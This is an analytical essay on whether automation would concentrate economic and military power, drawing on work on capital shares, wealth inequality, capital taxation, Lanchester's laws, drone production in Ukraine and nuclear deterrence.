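Enforcement is the greater problem. No court can order a country to dismantle its solar panels, and any country can leave the treaty on a year's notice. The Belfer Center's *New space race* points out that the rules date from a time when only governments could reach space. An article in The Space Review calls for agreement on how to govern space before mining begins to favour a single state, corporation or individual. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues for settling the rules early because, if an exclusive claim clearly broke international law, other countries would be more likely to act against it while they were still strong enough.

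### What to watch for

The four forms of concentration would look different from an early stage.

| Form | Signs that it is happening | Signs against it |
|---|---|---|
| One country | Its share of the world's factories, robots and chips rises, and it restricts sales of AI services abroad | Its companies build most of their new plants in other countries |
| A bloc of allies | Members adopt the same export rules and invest mainly in one another | Members make separate deals with outsiders |
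| One company | Its lead in AI lengthens, its share of compute nears half, and it buys or builds factories | Rivals match its models within a few months |
| Companies of one country | They own a rising share of new plants abroad, and more profits and AI fees flow home | Host governments tax the fees or require local owners |

No single number can distinguish all four. For instance, a count of robots by country would not show foreign ownership. Comparing a country's GDP with its national income would show some of it, because national income excludes the profits that foreign owners earn there. Those profits are why Ireland's GDP is already much larger than its national income.

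Some of the signs have other explanations. A developer might keep its best model to itself to gain an advantage over its customers, but it might also consider the model too dangerous to sell. The doubling time of its factories would be more informative. A company with a lead of a few months would have no realistic chance of outgrowing the world if its factories took a year to double, but if they took a month, governments would have very little time to respond.

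In space, the most important sign would be a mine or factory that made its own solar panels and used them to expand. One company's rising share of launches would be an earlier but weaker sign, since that company might still carry equipment for anyone who paid.

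## Would automation concentrate the ownership of capital?

If machines did all the work, nearly all income would go to their owners. Wealth in the United States is already distributed much less equally than income, so full automation would make incomes more unequal even if nobody's share of the wealth changed. Trammell and Patel argue that ownership would then keep concentrating for as long as some people saved more, or earned higher returns, than others. Several critics doubt that labour's share of income will ever fall to zero. One adds that the tax Trammell and Patel propose would lower wages in the meantime.

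### Why the rich have not ended up with everything

In *Capital in the Twenty-first Century* (2013), the economist Thomas Piketty argued that inequality tends to grow from one generation to the next until a war or a spendthrift heir interrupts it. Rich people save more of their income. They also earn higher returns, because they can hire better money managers and choose from more investments. Between 1980 and 2010, for example, American universities with larger endowments earned higher returns on them.

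Trammell and Patel think Piketty was wrong about the past, because capital and labour have been gross complements. They compare capital to water in a desert. A few people who own all the oases can charge a lot for water. If one of them digs another well, he earns more but slightly lowers the price for the rest. If they all keep digging, the price eventually falls by more than the quantity rises, and together they earn less than before. Likewise, when rich people all build more machines, each machine earns less, and wages rise because each worker has more equipment.

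The strength of this correction depends on the elasticity of substitution. If wages rise by 1% relative to the cost of machines and firms respond by using 2% more machines per worker, the elasticity is 2. When the elasticity σ is constant, the shares of income follow the formula

capital share / labour share = c × (K/L)^((σ − 1)/σ)

where K/L is capital per worker and c is a constant. Suppose the capital share starts at 35%, so the ratio on the left is 35/65, or 0.54. At an elasticity of 0.5 the exponent is −1. Doubling capital per worker then halves the ratio to 0.27, and the capital share falls to 21%. At an elasticity of 2 the exponent is one half, so the ratio rises to 0.76 and the capital share to 43%.

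| Elasticity | Capital share after 1 doubling | After 3 doublings | After 10 doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 21% | 6% | 0.05% |
| 1 | 35% | 35% | 35% |
| 1.25 | 38% | 45% | 68% |
| 2 | 43% | 60% | 94.5% |

Most estimates of the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor are below 1. Trammell and Patel expect AI and robots to push it above 1, in which case saving would raise capital's share of income instead of lowering it. How long this took would depend on how fast capital per worker grew. Capital per worker would take 300 years to double ten times if it doubled every 30 years, but ten years if it doubled every year.

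Wages can rise while the labour share falls. In the bottom right corner of the table, wages are almost 12 times as high as at the start, while the income of capital owners is about 380 times as high. Autor and Kausik (2026) prove in *Resolving the automation paradox* that in a competitive economy with constant returns to scale, the labour share that maximises wages depends only on capital per worker. In the formula Y = K^α × L^(1 − α), for example, that share is 1/ln(K/L). If K is ten times L in the model's units, the share is 43%, so automation raises wages until the labour share has fallen to that level and lowers them afterwards. If K is only twice L, as in the earlier example of countries that export goods made with cheap labour, the formula gives a number above 1, so any further automation lowers wages.

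### Who owns capital now

Among Americans, ownership of shares in public companies is even more unequal than wealth overall. The Gini coefficient is probably over 0.9 for these shares, compared with 0.75 for wealth and 0.42 for income. Wealth here means what people own minus what they owe, and for about a quarter of Americans it is zero or negative. The wealth figure is uncertain, since Trammell and Patel originally gave 0.83, from a 2023 report by the bank UBS, and replaced it after the report went offline.

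Trammell and Patel calculated the coefficient for public shares from the holdings of four groups of American households in 2023. Nobody seems to have measured it directly.

| Households by wealth | Part of all publicly traded shares they own |
|---|---|
| Richest 1% | 54% |
| Next 9% | 39% |
| Next 40% | 6% |
| Poorest 50% | 1% |

If everyone within a group owned the same amount, the coefficient would be 0.90. The true value is probably higher, because holdings within the richest 1% are very unequal.

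Owning shares would matter more than owning a house because automation would make companies more productive, but not houses. Real estate makes up about half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans. A cheap house in Kansas City doesn't help make robots, and it includes little valuable land. Most of its price is for the building, while the price of the median American house would buy 400 acres of pasture in Montana.

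Private companies are even harder for ordinary savers to own. Their share of American non-financial corporate capital rose from 8% in 2000 to 19%. Trammell and Patel attribute this to the growing importance of secret technology, which large investors can pay experts to assess. Small investors cannot, so they offer less for the shares. *Let them eat Nvidia chips*, a review of their essay, notes that far fewer companies have gone public since 2021. Databricks, a data company, was still raising billions privately in its Series L round, a late stage given that funding rounds are normally lettered from A.

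One of the essay's examples is out of date. In December 2025 the sultan of Oman could invest in xAI, but an American saving for retirement could not. Since June 2026 anyone has been able to buy shares in SpaceX, which owns xAI, though those buyers missed the earlier growth.

Evidence that income is moving from labour to capital is mixed. The capital share in developed countries has historically stayed between 20% and 40%. It recently reached 44% in American business outside farming, but it is lower and has changed less in the economy as a whole. Haver Analytics' *AI and Labor's Share of Income* (2026) treats a fall in labour's share as the surest sign that companies are adopting AI agents, but labour's share also falls when companies gain the power to charge higher prices.

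### Automation and returns to wealth since 1980

Automation can concentrate wealth long before machines replace everyone. Moll, Rachel and Restrepo (2022), in *Uneven Growth*, built a model in which people save and build fortunes, and each year a fraction p of them lose everything. They might die without passing on their money, for example, or put it all into a business that fails. The return on wealth, r, has to be high enough to make people keep rebuilding the capital that these losses use up:

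r − ρ = p × θ × α

Here ρ is the rate at which people discount the future, θ measures how reluctant they are to postpone consumption, and α is the capital share after subtracting depreciation. With ρ at 4.5% and θ at 2, the values Moll and colleagues use, a capital share of 20% gives a gap of 1.8 percentage points. Automation that raised the share to 30% would widen the gap to 2.7 points. Surviving fortunes would then grow faster and pull further away from the rest.

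In the basic model, α is also the "tail index", a measure of income inequality at the very top. An index of 0.54 means the richest tenth of the top 1% receive 35% of that group's income, and an index of 0.65 means they receive 45%.

Moll and colleagues then used a fuller version of the model, with risky investments, to estimate how automation changed American incomes between 1980 and 2014. They assumed that automation caused all of the rise in capital's share of income over those years, from 34.5% to 42.8%. In the model, income falls by 5–10% for most of the poorer half and rises by 55% for the top 0.1%. The tail index, a measure of inequality among top incomes, rises from 0.54 to 0.65, which is 70–75% of the observed rise. Workers do badly partly because this kind of automation raises productivity by only about 2%, and much of that gain goes to investors as higher returns.

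Moll and colleagues estimate that the return on rich investors' wealth rose by 0.5–2 percentage points after 1980, in line with the model, even though interest rates on safe government debt fell over the same period. Rich investors own mostly businesses and borrow about 30 cents for every dollar of their own, so lower interest rates help them.

Assuming that automation caused the whole increase in the capital share overstates its effect, since companies also raised their prices further above costs. The model is more useful for showing how automation affects inequality than for measuring the size of the effect. In the basic model, inequality settles at a level that is set by the capital share and could be very high. As the capital share (α) approaches 1, so does the tail index, and the richest tenth of any top group receive nearly all of that group's income.

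### Would inequality settle or keep rising?

In *Capital, Predistribution and Redistribution* (Crooked Timber, 2016), Piketty explained that in his theory, a wider gap between the return on capital and the growth rate raises the level at which wealth inequality settles. He added that the gap is not a problem in itself, since it also exists in models where everyone owns the same amount.

After full automation, inequality would level off if everyone paid the same tax rate, saved the same share of their income, earned the same return and never suffered a large loss. Trammell and Patel suggest that the Gini coefficient for income would then be 0.95. The highest recorded in any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. Trammell and Patel expect inequality to keep rising, because people would save different shares of their income and earn different returns.

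Suppose two families start with equal fortunes and live entirely on their investments. One reinvests 90% of its returns and the other 60%.

| Yearly return | Thriftier family's part of their combined wealth after 10 years | After 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 54% | 61% |
| 50% | 75% | 96% |

At today's returns on capital, the wealth gap between a family that saves more and one that saves less grows slowly enough for wages, taxes and bad luck to close it. At the returns that full automation might bring, the thriftier family would own almost everything within one generation, whatever its reasons for saving. It could overtake the other family even if it started out poorer.

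Unequal returns would also concentrate ownership. Young companies produce much of each year's growth, often before the public can buy their shares. Today, these companies also make their founders and early employees rich, which brings new people into the top of the wealth distribution. If AI systems founded companies, the owners of those systems would collect the founders' gains as well. AI could instead narrow the gap in returns by giving small investors better advice or by making secret technology easier to value. Trammell and Patel doubt that it would close the gap completely.

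Inheritance would matter more too. Most people today save from their wages and spend those savings in retirement. Without wages, children would have only what their parents gave them, and a family that spent its fortune could not earn it back. Trammell and Patel therefore expect more families to use trusts that leave money to descendants but stop them from spending it quickly. Charitable foundations could also grow very large. American foundations must spend at least 5% of their assets each year, but one that earned 50% could meet that requirement and still grow quickly.

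Who ends up owning capital would also depend heavily on attitudes to risk. An investment might, for example, either triple in value or lose everything each year, with equal chances. Someone who puts all their wealth into it every year gains 50% a year on average, but has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of having any money left after ten years. Someone who invests a quarter of their wealth each year and keeps the rest in cash typically gains 6% a year. A quarter is the share given by the Kelly rule, a formula for maximizing long-run growth. If everyone saved at the same rate, people who roughly followed this rule would almost certainly own nearly everything, given enough time.

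These forecasts assume that people will still own the capital. One commenter on the essay expects AI systems to end up with most of it, because they would understand new kinds of investment better than human investors could.

### Could labour keep part of its share?

Albrecht (*Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, 2026) accepts that AI could raise capital's share of income, perhaps to 70%, but thinks Trammell and Patel are too quick to conclude that it would reach 100%. For labour's share to vanish, he argues, either people must become worthless at every task or capital must grow without limit. Capital grows without limit only if each additional machine earns enough to cover its depreciation and give savers the return they require. Savers might want 3–5% a year, and AI hardware loses around 30% of its value a year, mostly because newer hardware makes it obsolete. New machines would therefore have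 to keep earning about 33% a year forever.

Obsolescence seems unlikely to stop accumulation early. Chips lose value quickly, but they are a small part of the capital in Binder's automated economy, and that capital would earn about 79% a year after replacing what wears out. Accumulation would be harder to sustain forever, because land and energy would eventually run short. But Albrecht's objection has little bearing on the first several doublings, and a capital share of 70% would already make a large difference. If people owned all capital as unequally as Americans own public shares, the richest 1% would receive 54% of capital income, or 38% of all income, before counting their wages.

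Labour could also keep its share if people went on wanting things made by other people. According to Slashdot's *Stratechery Pushes Back on AI Capital Dystopia Predictions*, the technology analyst Ben Thompson argues that people will still prefer human-made content and human connection. Trammell examined this idea in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026) and found that even a mild preference could be enough. He imagines a consumer whose satisfaction is

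10 × (1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L))

where K is the quantity of machine-made goods and L the quantity of human performances, such as concerts. Machine-made goods can provide up to ten units of satisfaction and performances only one. But the supply of performances is fixed, because there are only so many people. If L stays at 1, prices adjust so that performances take 12% of spending when K is 2, 52% when K is 5 and 99% when K is 10. By then the consumer has so many machine-made goods that another one is almost worthless.

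Trammell still thinks labour's share of income will probably fall towards zero. People would also bid up the price of other scarce things, such as natural beaches. Governments might never feel they had enough weapons, because what counts is having more than their rivals. Human performances take time to enjoy, and people would have to give up better entertainment to attend them.

His strongest argument is that companies keep inventing new products. If Coke and 7Up were the only soft drinks, and the supply of 7Up grew without limit while the supply of Coke stayed the same, people would end up spending most of their money on Coke. In reality, the supply of Coke wasn't limited, and original Coke's share of American soft drink sales still fell from over 50% in 1940 to under 20% as other companies introduced new drinks. Intelligent machines could likewise invent new uses for themselves. Chess is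 one exception, since people pay more to watch humans than computers that play far better. But all wages in American arts, entertainment and recreation total less than 0.6% of GDP, so this kind of work would have to grow enormously to replace what people earn now.

Competition could limit what the owners of AI companies gain. Railways benefited the people who shipped goods on them more than the people who owned them, and cheap AI could similarly benefit its users. But many of those users would be companies, whose owners would collect part of the gain. Lower prices would help everyone with money to spend, but they wouldn't change who owned the factories.

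### Who would pay a tax on capital?

Trammell and Patel propose a global tax on capital, with much higher rates for the rich. Albrecht replies that workers would end up paying it for as long as labour still mattered. Suppose savers insist on earning 4% after tax. If the government takes half of their returns, companies must pay them 8%, so they use fewer machines and each worker produces less. To a first approximation,

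fall in wages = rise in the cost of using capital × capital share / labour share

If a tax makes capital 10% more expensive to use, wages fall by about 5% when capital receives 35% of income and by about 23% when it receives 70%. Partial automation would therefore make the tax reduce wages more, by raising capital's share of income.

Albrecht's result that workers would pay all of the tax depends on savers refusing to accept any lower return, however long the tax lasts. In Moll and colleagues' model, people save less when returns fall but don't stop saving, so owners would pay part of the tax. Moll and colleagues also say that much of the evidence suggests saving responds less to returns than they assumed. Albrecht is probably right that workers would pay some of the tax, but his case that they would pay all of it is weaker.

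After full automation, a tax on capital could not lower wages, because there would be none. Its main drawback would be slower growth. If capital earns 50% a year and its owners reinvest 90% of what they keep, the economy grows at 45% a year without a tax. If the government takes a fifth of the returns and hands the money out for people to spend, growth falls to 36%, and after ten years the economy is about half as large as it would have been. People without capital would still be much better off with the tax, since they would receive nothing without it.

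A flat tax on consumption would avoid this cost, because it takes the same share of someone's money whether they spend it now or later. The government could divide the revenue equally among everyone. *Income and inequality under asymptotically full automation* (Bond and Kremens, 2023) also favours a tax-funded basic income if all national income ends up going to capital owners. But a flat consumption tax would not stop ownership from concentrating, which matters if owning the machines also brings political power. Rich people could also delay spending in the hope that a later government would lower the rate.

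Taxes on land avoid the two problems that economists associate with taxes on capital, because landlords can't move land abroad or produce less of it. But only about 5% of the world's income comes from natural resources, and nobody would want to own land if the tax on it were higher than the rent.

### If owners move their capital abroad

Any country that taxed capital when others did not would lose much of it. Robot factories would not need local workers, so investors could quickly build new ones almost anywhere, including in international waters.

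Large countries can pressure tax havens today because the havens are small. In 2010 the United States threatened foreign banks with a 30% tax on payments to them unless they reported their American customers, and Switzerland gave up its banking secrecy. A haven that attracted much of the world's robot industry might grow too large to threaten.

Such a tax could be easier to enforce because a tax haven's factories would need advanced chips, and the few countries that control chip production could refuse to supply the haven. Those countries would first have to agree among themselves, though each would gain by offering investors a lower tax than the others. Albrecht points out that even under a worldwide agreement, owners could still avoid the tax by spending their money instead of investing it.

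### Giving more people a share

Governments could also help more people become owners. Trammell and Patel suggest letting banks invest savings deposits in a wider range of companies, with stronger deposit insurance, and making it cheaper for companies to go public. They also mention a 2025 proposal by Nick Bostrom to merge frontier AI projects into a few publicly traded companies that governments would regulate like utilities. These measures would reduce rich investors' advantage in returns, but would not help people with no savings to invest.

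Taxing large inheritances and adding to small ones would reach those people. It might also discourage saving less than taxing people while they are alive, because about half of what people leave to their heirs is money they had kept in case they lived longer. A more unusual idea is to make rich people spend a minimum share of their wealth each year, as American foundations must, so that the fortunes of the most determined savers could not outgrow everyone else's. If the government confiscated whatever they failed to spend, this rule would amount to a 100% tax on saving above a limit, and would slow growth as much as such a tax.

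Workers might also want insurance against automation. An insurer could, for example, promise to pay them if labour's share of national income fell below 40%. Every customer would claim at once, so the insurer would need to own assets that rose in value when labour's share fell, such as shares in chipmakers and robot companies. People could get similar protection by buying those shares themselves, but 42% of Americans own no shares.

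A government could buy shares for everyone and pay out the dividends equally. If labour's share fell from 65% of national income to 30%, capital income would make up the other 70%, and replacing the lost 35 points would take half of it. The government would therefore need to own half of the country's capital. Buying it would cost much less before investors expected automation than after.

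## Does a larger industrial base give military dominance?

In long wars between industrial powers, the side that made more weapons has usually won. But production takes time to affect a war, and an army can waste its weapons through bad tactics. Nuclear weapons limit this advantage much more. If a few dozen of a state's warheads survive an attack, it can destroy the main cities of a country many times richer. To dominate such a state, a country with automated factories would have to find and disable, or shoot down, nearly all of its warheads, and rivals might attack before it could.

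### How output becomes force

In a long war, replacing losses matters more than the weapons an army starts with. In 1943, Germany and the Soviet Union each lost more tanks than they had at the start of the year, according to a 2023 essay by the political scientist Stephen Biddle that Vandenbroeck reproduces. Armies also use up fuel, spare parts and ammunition, and need lorries and ships to deliver them. Russia makes more artillery munitions than NATO, according to AEI's *The Future of War*, but it uses so many that it has had to get most of them from North Korea.

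A larger economy can also pay for more research, which makes its weapons better as well as more numerous. In a podcast for Forethought, Davidson and MacAskill suggest that having twice a rival's GDP could mean a 30-year lead in technology, enough for military dominance. Thirty years is roughly how long the American economy now takes to double. The American economy is three doublings larger than the British one, but British weapons are not 90 years behind, because Britain buys and copies foreign technology. So the argument works only if the leader can stop its technology from spreading.

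Binder argues that automation would also remove the limits that population places on military power. In past wars, every soldier was someone who couldn't work in a factory. An automated economy would need no workers to build its arsenal and ever fewer soldiers to use it, so a small state with such an economy could field more firepower than a populous state without one. If the small state had four times its rival's output, it could spend 10% of that output on war and match a rival spending 40%.

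The side with the larger industrial base would still have to convert its factories to weapons production. Even in the wartime surges that Epoch AI studied, factories needed months or years to expand, so a rival with a large existing arsenal would have some time to use it.

### What numbers are worth in battle

During the First World War, the British engineer Frederick Lanchester published a simple model of how numbers affect a battle. Two forces, A and B, shoot at each other, and each loses units at a rate that depends on how many enemies are firing:

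dA/dt = −bB and dB/dt = −aA

Here a is the number of enemies that one unit of A destroys per hour, and b is the same for B. It follows that aA² − bB² stays constant throughout the battle, so each side's strength is its effectiveness per unit times the square of its numbers. This is Lanchester's square law. A force of 100 that faces 200 needs

a × 100² = b × 200², or a = 4b

to fight on equal terms. It has to be four times as effective per unit because the larger force has twice the firepower and also spreads the enemy's fire over twice as many targets. If the units are equally good, the larger force destroys all 100 enemies and keeps √(200² − 100²), or about 173, of its own.

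Lanchester's square law assumes that every unit can see and hit any enemy, that it moves to a new target as soon as it has destroyed the last, and that neither side gets reinforcements. In a narrow pass, where only a few units can fight at once, the extra ones have to wait. If both sides fire blindly into the area where the other is hiding, the larger force gives the enemy more to hit. In both cases strength rises only in proportion to numbers, and a force of 100 facing 200 needs to be only twice as effective per unit to match it.

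Drones that explode on impact break another assumption, because they cannot fight again after a successful attack. If one in five hits its target, 1,000 drones score 200 hits and 2,000 score 400, so hits rise only in proportion to numbers. They can rise faster than that when the enemy can shoot drones down. If a defence can stop 80 drones at once, 20 get through in an attack by 100, and 40 in an attack by 120. The naval analyst Wayne Hughes developed equations of this kind for ships that exchange missiles. Davis (2025), in *Drones and the Changing Character of War*, applies both Hughes's and Lanchester's equations to cheap drones, and expects drone production to accelerate.

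### What past wars show

The Second World War is the best-known case of the side with the larger industrial base winning. *Why the Rich Won* (Harrison, 2004) adds up what the main countries on each side produced while they were at war.

| | Allies | Axis | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years of service by soldiers | 106 million | 77 million | 1.4 |
| Combat aircraft | 370,000 | 144,000 | 2.6 |
| Artillery and other guns | 1.36 million | 462,000 | 2.9 |
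| Tanks and self-propelled guns | 216,000 | 51,000 | 4.3 |
| Major warships | 8,999 | 1,734 | 5.2 |

In World War II, the Allies' advantage in weapons was much larger than their advantage in soldiers. According to Harrison (1998) in *The economics of World War II*, it was also mostly larger than their advantage in GDP, which for the great powers was 2.4 to 1 before the war, 2 to 1 in 1941 and 3.3 to 1 in 1944. He thinks material superiority decided the war because the two sides' leadership and morale tended to become about equal over time. British or American troops often lost when they met the same number of Axis troops with the same equipment.

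In the Second World War, the economically weaker side was winning until the end of 1941. Germany and Japan had planned short wars, hoping to defeat their enemies before the enemies' economies could matter, and Germany beat France this way in 1940. Military strength also depends on how much of its economy a government devotes to arms. The Soviet economy was about as large as Germany's before the war and considerably smaller by 1942, but Stalin's planners diverted so much of it to arms that the Soviet army still had more weapons than the German army.

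Two world wars are a small sample, but Beckley, in *The Power of Nations* (2018), compared measures of national resources with the outcomes of wars and disputes over the last two centuries. He argues that totals such as GDP mislead because a country must use much of its resources to feed, govern and protect its own people. To estimate what remains, he multiplies GDP by GDP per person, so a country with half its rival's GDP but four times its GDP per person scores twice as high. This measure predicted the winners better than GDP alone or a widely used index that combines population, steel, energy use and military strength.

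Beckley uses the Opium Wars of the nineteenth century to show that a larger economy does not guarantee victory. China's GDP and defence budget were more than twice Britain's, and its army of 800,000 faced a British force of 7,000, but China lost. His earlier study, summarised in Wilson Quarterly (2010), found that income per person was the best single predictor of victory in 381 battles since 1900. High income goes with good technology, infrastructure and education, so these results do not show that factories alone win battles. They do suggest why automation could matter so much, since robots need maintenance but no schools, pensions or food, and a state that relied on them could spend more of its output on war.

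In *Military Power* (Princeton University Press, 2004), Biddle disputes the importance of resources. He writes that the standard measures of capability predict military outcomes no better than a coin toss, and he thinks how armies use their forces matters more. Since 1918 the best armies have survived modern firepower by spreading out, hiding, suppressing the enemy's fire and letting small units move independently. An army that cannot do this may lose its extra tanks before they have any effect.

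The Ashbrook Center's *Transformation* describes how Biddle tested this on three battles where numbers or technology should have explained the result, and then on statistical data and computer simulations. One of the battles was Operation Goodwood in July 1944, when the British tried to break out of Normandy. The attack failed, and they lost more than 30% of their armour on the continent in three days. But the Allies won in Normandy within weeks, partly because they could replace the tanks. Biddle's evidence better explains who wins a battle, while Harrison's better explains who wins a war that lasts long enough for factories to matter.

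AI might also make military skill easier to produce. It takes years to train officers who can coordinate small units, but a country could copy a good control program to every drone it built. But every drone would then share any weakness in the program.

### What drones have achieved in Ukraine

Ukraine made 800,000 drones in 2023, 2.2 million in 2024 and at least 4 million in 2025, and it plans to make 7 million in 2026, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine will build 7 million drones in 2026*. Most are first-person-view (FPV) drones, which an operator steers into a target using video from the drone's camera. Ukraine's forces expected to receive 3 million FPV drones in 2025, nearly 2.5 times as many as in 2024, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine on track to receive total of 3 million FPV drones* (2025).

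Estimates of FPV drone production for 2026 differ widely. Charter97's *Украина задействует на передовой в два раза больше FPV-дронов, чем Россия* (2026) cites a report in The Times that gives just over 4.5 million. UA.News' *Ukraine could produce up to 9 million FPV drones this year* (2026) cites a Ukrainian serviceman who expects 8–9 million. That would use all of the industry's capacity, which the National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine's *Results of Ukraine’s Defense Industry in 2025* (2026) puts at more than 8 million a year. Világgazdaság's *Rémületes hírt közölt Oroszország* (2026) reports that Russia says its manufacturers can make over 15,000 a day, or about 5.5 million a year, roughly 30 times as many as three years earlier.

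The size of a country's economy has been a poor guide to how many drones it makes. Russia's economy is roughly ten times as large as Ukraine's, but in June 2026 Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Oleksandr Syrskyi, claimed that his forces were using 1.7 to 2 times as many FPV drones as Russia's. The United States makes only about 100,000 combat drones a year. Ukraine can compete partly because European countries pay for many of its drones. It also depends heavily on Chinese motors, batteries and sensors, according to Can Kasapoglu of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, so China could seriously damage Ukraine's production by cutting off exports.

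Ukraine claims that these drones made 819,737 successful strikes in 2025, all confirmed by video, and killed or seriously injured more than 240,000 Russian soldiers, according to Kyiv Post's *Ukraine Drone Troops Claim Big Russian Kill Scores, Announce Expansion Plans* (2026). That is about one hit for every five drones made. *Ukrainian drone units strike over 1 million targets since start of 2026* (Hodunova, 2026) reports that by mid-July 2026, Ukraine had claimed another million targets hit and 193,500 Russian soldiers killed or wounded. If these claims are accurate, monthly hits more than doubled from 2025 to 2026, while monthly casualties rose by only about half. The extra drones may have gone to less valuable targets, or Russian troops may have learned to avoid drones.

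Drones have not won the war in Ukraine for either side. Latvia's security service estimates that they cause 70–80% of deaths and injuries, and concludes that they make a strategic breakthrough less likely (hirado.hu's *Ukrajnai háború* (2026)). According to Syrskyi, drones quickly find and destroy any large group of troops within 40 km of the front, so soldiers on both sides can attack only on foot. CNAS's *Evolution Not Revolution* (2024) found that drones had given neither side a decisive edge, partly because each kept adapting to the other.

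The war offers only limited support for Binder's claim that automated forces would need ever fewer soldiers. In April 2026 President Zelensky announced that drones and ground robots had captured a Russian position without infantry for the first time, and that ground robots had carried out more than 22,000 missions in three months. But Russia plans to expand its drone force from 101,000 soldiers to 165,500 by the end of the year, according to Portal Obronny's *Bezzałogowy wyścig zbrojeń. Rosja planuje wyprodukować 7 mln dronów* (2026). If Russia makes the 7 million FPV drones that Ukraine expects, its drone force will have one soldier for every 42 of them. Drones that could find and attack targets on their own would need far fewer operators.

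Ukraine and Russia also have roughly similar numbers of drones, so their stalemate is weak evidence of how a war would go if one side had ten times as many as the other, or if one side had almost none.

### Why nuclear weapons limit the advantage

A nuclear-armed state can deter an attack without being able to win the war that would follow. It only needs enough warheads to survive and reach their targets for the damage to outweigh any gain. Britain's economy is about an eighth the size of America's, but it always keeps at least one submarine at sea, carrying up to 40 warheads under a limit it announced in 2010. If ten of them reached large cities, millions of people would die, and an attacker couldn't prevent this by making more tanks, even a thousand times as many.

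Missile defence would have to be almost perfect. If 100 warheads survive a first strike and the defence stops each with a probability of 90%, ten get through on average. For an even chance that none gets through, it would have to stop each with a probability of

0.5^(1/100) = 99.3%

By 2024 the interceptors that protect the United States from long-range missiles had hit their targets in 12 of 21 tests, or 57%. If interceptors failed independently, firing four at each warhead would raise the chance of a hit to 97%, but a good decoy could fool all four.

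More factories could help a country defend against ballistic missiles. Interceptors in orbit could hit a missile soon after launch, before it releases warheads and decoys, but only a few would be above the launch site at the right moment. *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (American Physical Society, 2025) estimated that stopping ten North Korean missiles launched together would take about 16,000 interceptors, and stopping 100 would take roughly ten times as many. No country could afford that today, but an economy that had doubled several times might. Even if missiles are cheaper than defences, that matters much less when the defender is 50 times richer than the attacker. The weaker state could still use cruise missiles or smuggle in a bomb.

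Submarines are another obstacle, since the attacker would have to destroy all of them at nearly the same time. If it had a 90% chance of finding and sinking each of four submarines, it would have about a one in three chance of missing at least one. A million underwater drones, spread evenly, would each have to watch about 360 square kilometres of ocean. An automated industry might be able to build ten million, but the other side would notice them and could destroy many, or keep its submarines in defended coastal waters.

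A cyber attack would have to disable every way of launching a country's nuclear weapons, and the attacker could not test it fully without revealing it. Britain's submarine commanders carry handwritten instructions from the prime minister in a safe, where hackers cannot alter them, in case an attack destroys the government.

Imperfect methods could do more in combination. If a first strike left 5% of a rival's 300 warheads and the defence missed 10% of those, then on average

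300 × 0.05 × 0.10 = 1.5

warheads would get through, with about a 22% chance that none did. Few governments would accept those odds, but a reckless one might. The rival could respond by building more warheads, moving them more often or preparing to launch as soon as it detected an attack, which would make accidental war more likely.

Analysts disagree about how secure nuclear forces are. Keir Lieber and Daryl Press (2017) argue in *The New Era of Counterforce* that accurate weapons and better sensors have already made arsenals much easier to destroy. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani (2025) think in *The End of Mutual Assured Destruction?* that AI is unlikely to remove deterrence, because an attacker would need near certainty that it had found all of the other side's nuclear weapons. These views are compatible, because a small arsenal on land could become vulnerable while a large one with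 submarines continued to deter. An economic lead would first threaten the deterrents of states like North Korea, and would have to grow much larger before it threatened those of Russia or China.

### Why rivals might attack first

A country that expects to become much weaker has a reason to fight while it can still win. The political scientist James Fearon explained in 1995 why bargaining may not prevent such a war. Suppose two countries dispute something worth 100, and a war today would give each an even chance of winning and cause each 20 in losses. War is then worth 0.5 × 100 − 20 = 30 to each, so both would prefer a deal in which the rising country gives its rival 40. But if the rival's chance of winning will fall to 10% in three years, war will then be worth 0.1 × 100 − 20 = −10 to it, and the rising country could take back the 40. The rival might therefore fight now because it cannot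 trust the rising country to keep the deal.

Japan faced a similar decision in 1941. The United States had a much larger economy and was rearming, and that summer it cut off Japan's oil. Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December. But fear of decline does not always lead to war. Some American officials wanted to destroy the Soviet and later the Chinese nuclear programmes before they could succeed, but the United States never attacked either one.

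Sabotage is less risky than war. The computer worm Stuxnet damaged about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges in 2009 and 2010, but Iran went on enriching uranium. Saboteurs would do the most harm to an automated economy by attacking chip factories and power stations, which other countries could not quickly replace. A blockade could stop imports of ore, oil or machine parts, but it would work less well once the country could produce most of these itself.

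Rivals would probably notice an industrial lead developing. Binder expects the first doubling of output to take several years, and new factories and power stations are visible by satellite. This would give rivals time to copy the technology or negotiate, but also to prepare an attack. A faster takeoff would leave less time for any of these.

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that the threat of sabotage could keep the peace. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with mutual assured destruction. If a state tried to gain sole control of superintelligent AI, its rivals would disable the project. They could start with spying and covert cyber attacks and, if those failed, attack power plants or bomb data centres. Each government would expect this and so would not try. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think something like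 this already exists, and want governments to make it more stable by agreeing on what would provoke an attack and building data centres far from cities.

Critics doubt that governments could tell when to act. Jason Ross Arnold (2025), in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, points out that a breakthrough might come from a better algorithm and leave no sign visible to satellites, so a government could miss a real threat or attack a harmless project. MAIM also requires a government to strike first on the basis of intelligence reports, whereas nuclear deterrence threatens punishment after an attack that everyone can recognise. If the target has nuclear weapons, bombing its data centres could start the war that the policy is meant to prevent. Supporters reply that AI companies are poor at keeping secrets, and that even an uncertain threat can make a government more cautious.

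Factories are much easier to see than a new algorithm, which helps this kind of deterrence, but there is no obvious point at which a growing industry becomes unacceptable. Any country that built more robot factories could say they were for a civilian purpose, such as making houses cheaper.

### Winning, coercing and ruling

Nuclear weapons protect a state's survival much better than its lesser interests. Argentina seized the Falkland Islands in 1982 although Britain had nuclear weapons, and Ukraine regularly strikes targets inside Russia. A country with an overwhelming industrial lead could similarly pressure a nuclear power without invading it. It might take a disputed island, stop the nuclear power's ships or disable its satellites, and each of these losses would probably be too small to justify nuclear war. It could also withhold machines that the nuclear power needed. Over time, the nuclear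 power might keep its government and territory but lose most of its influence abroad.

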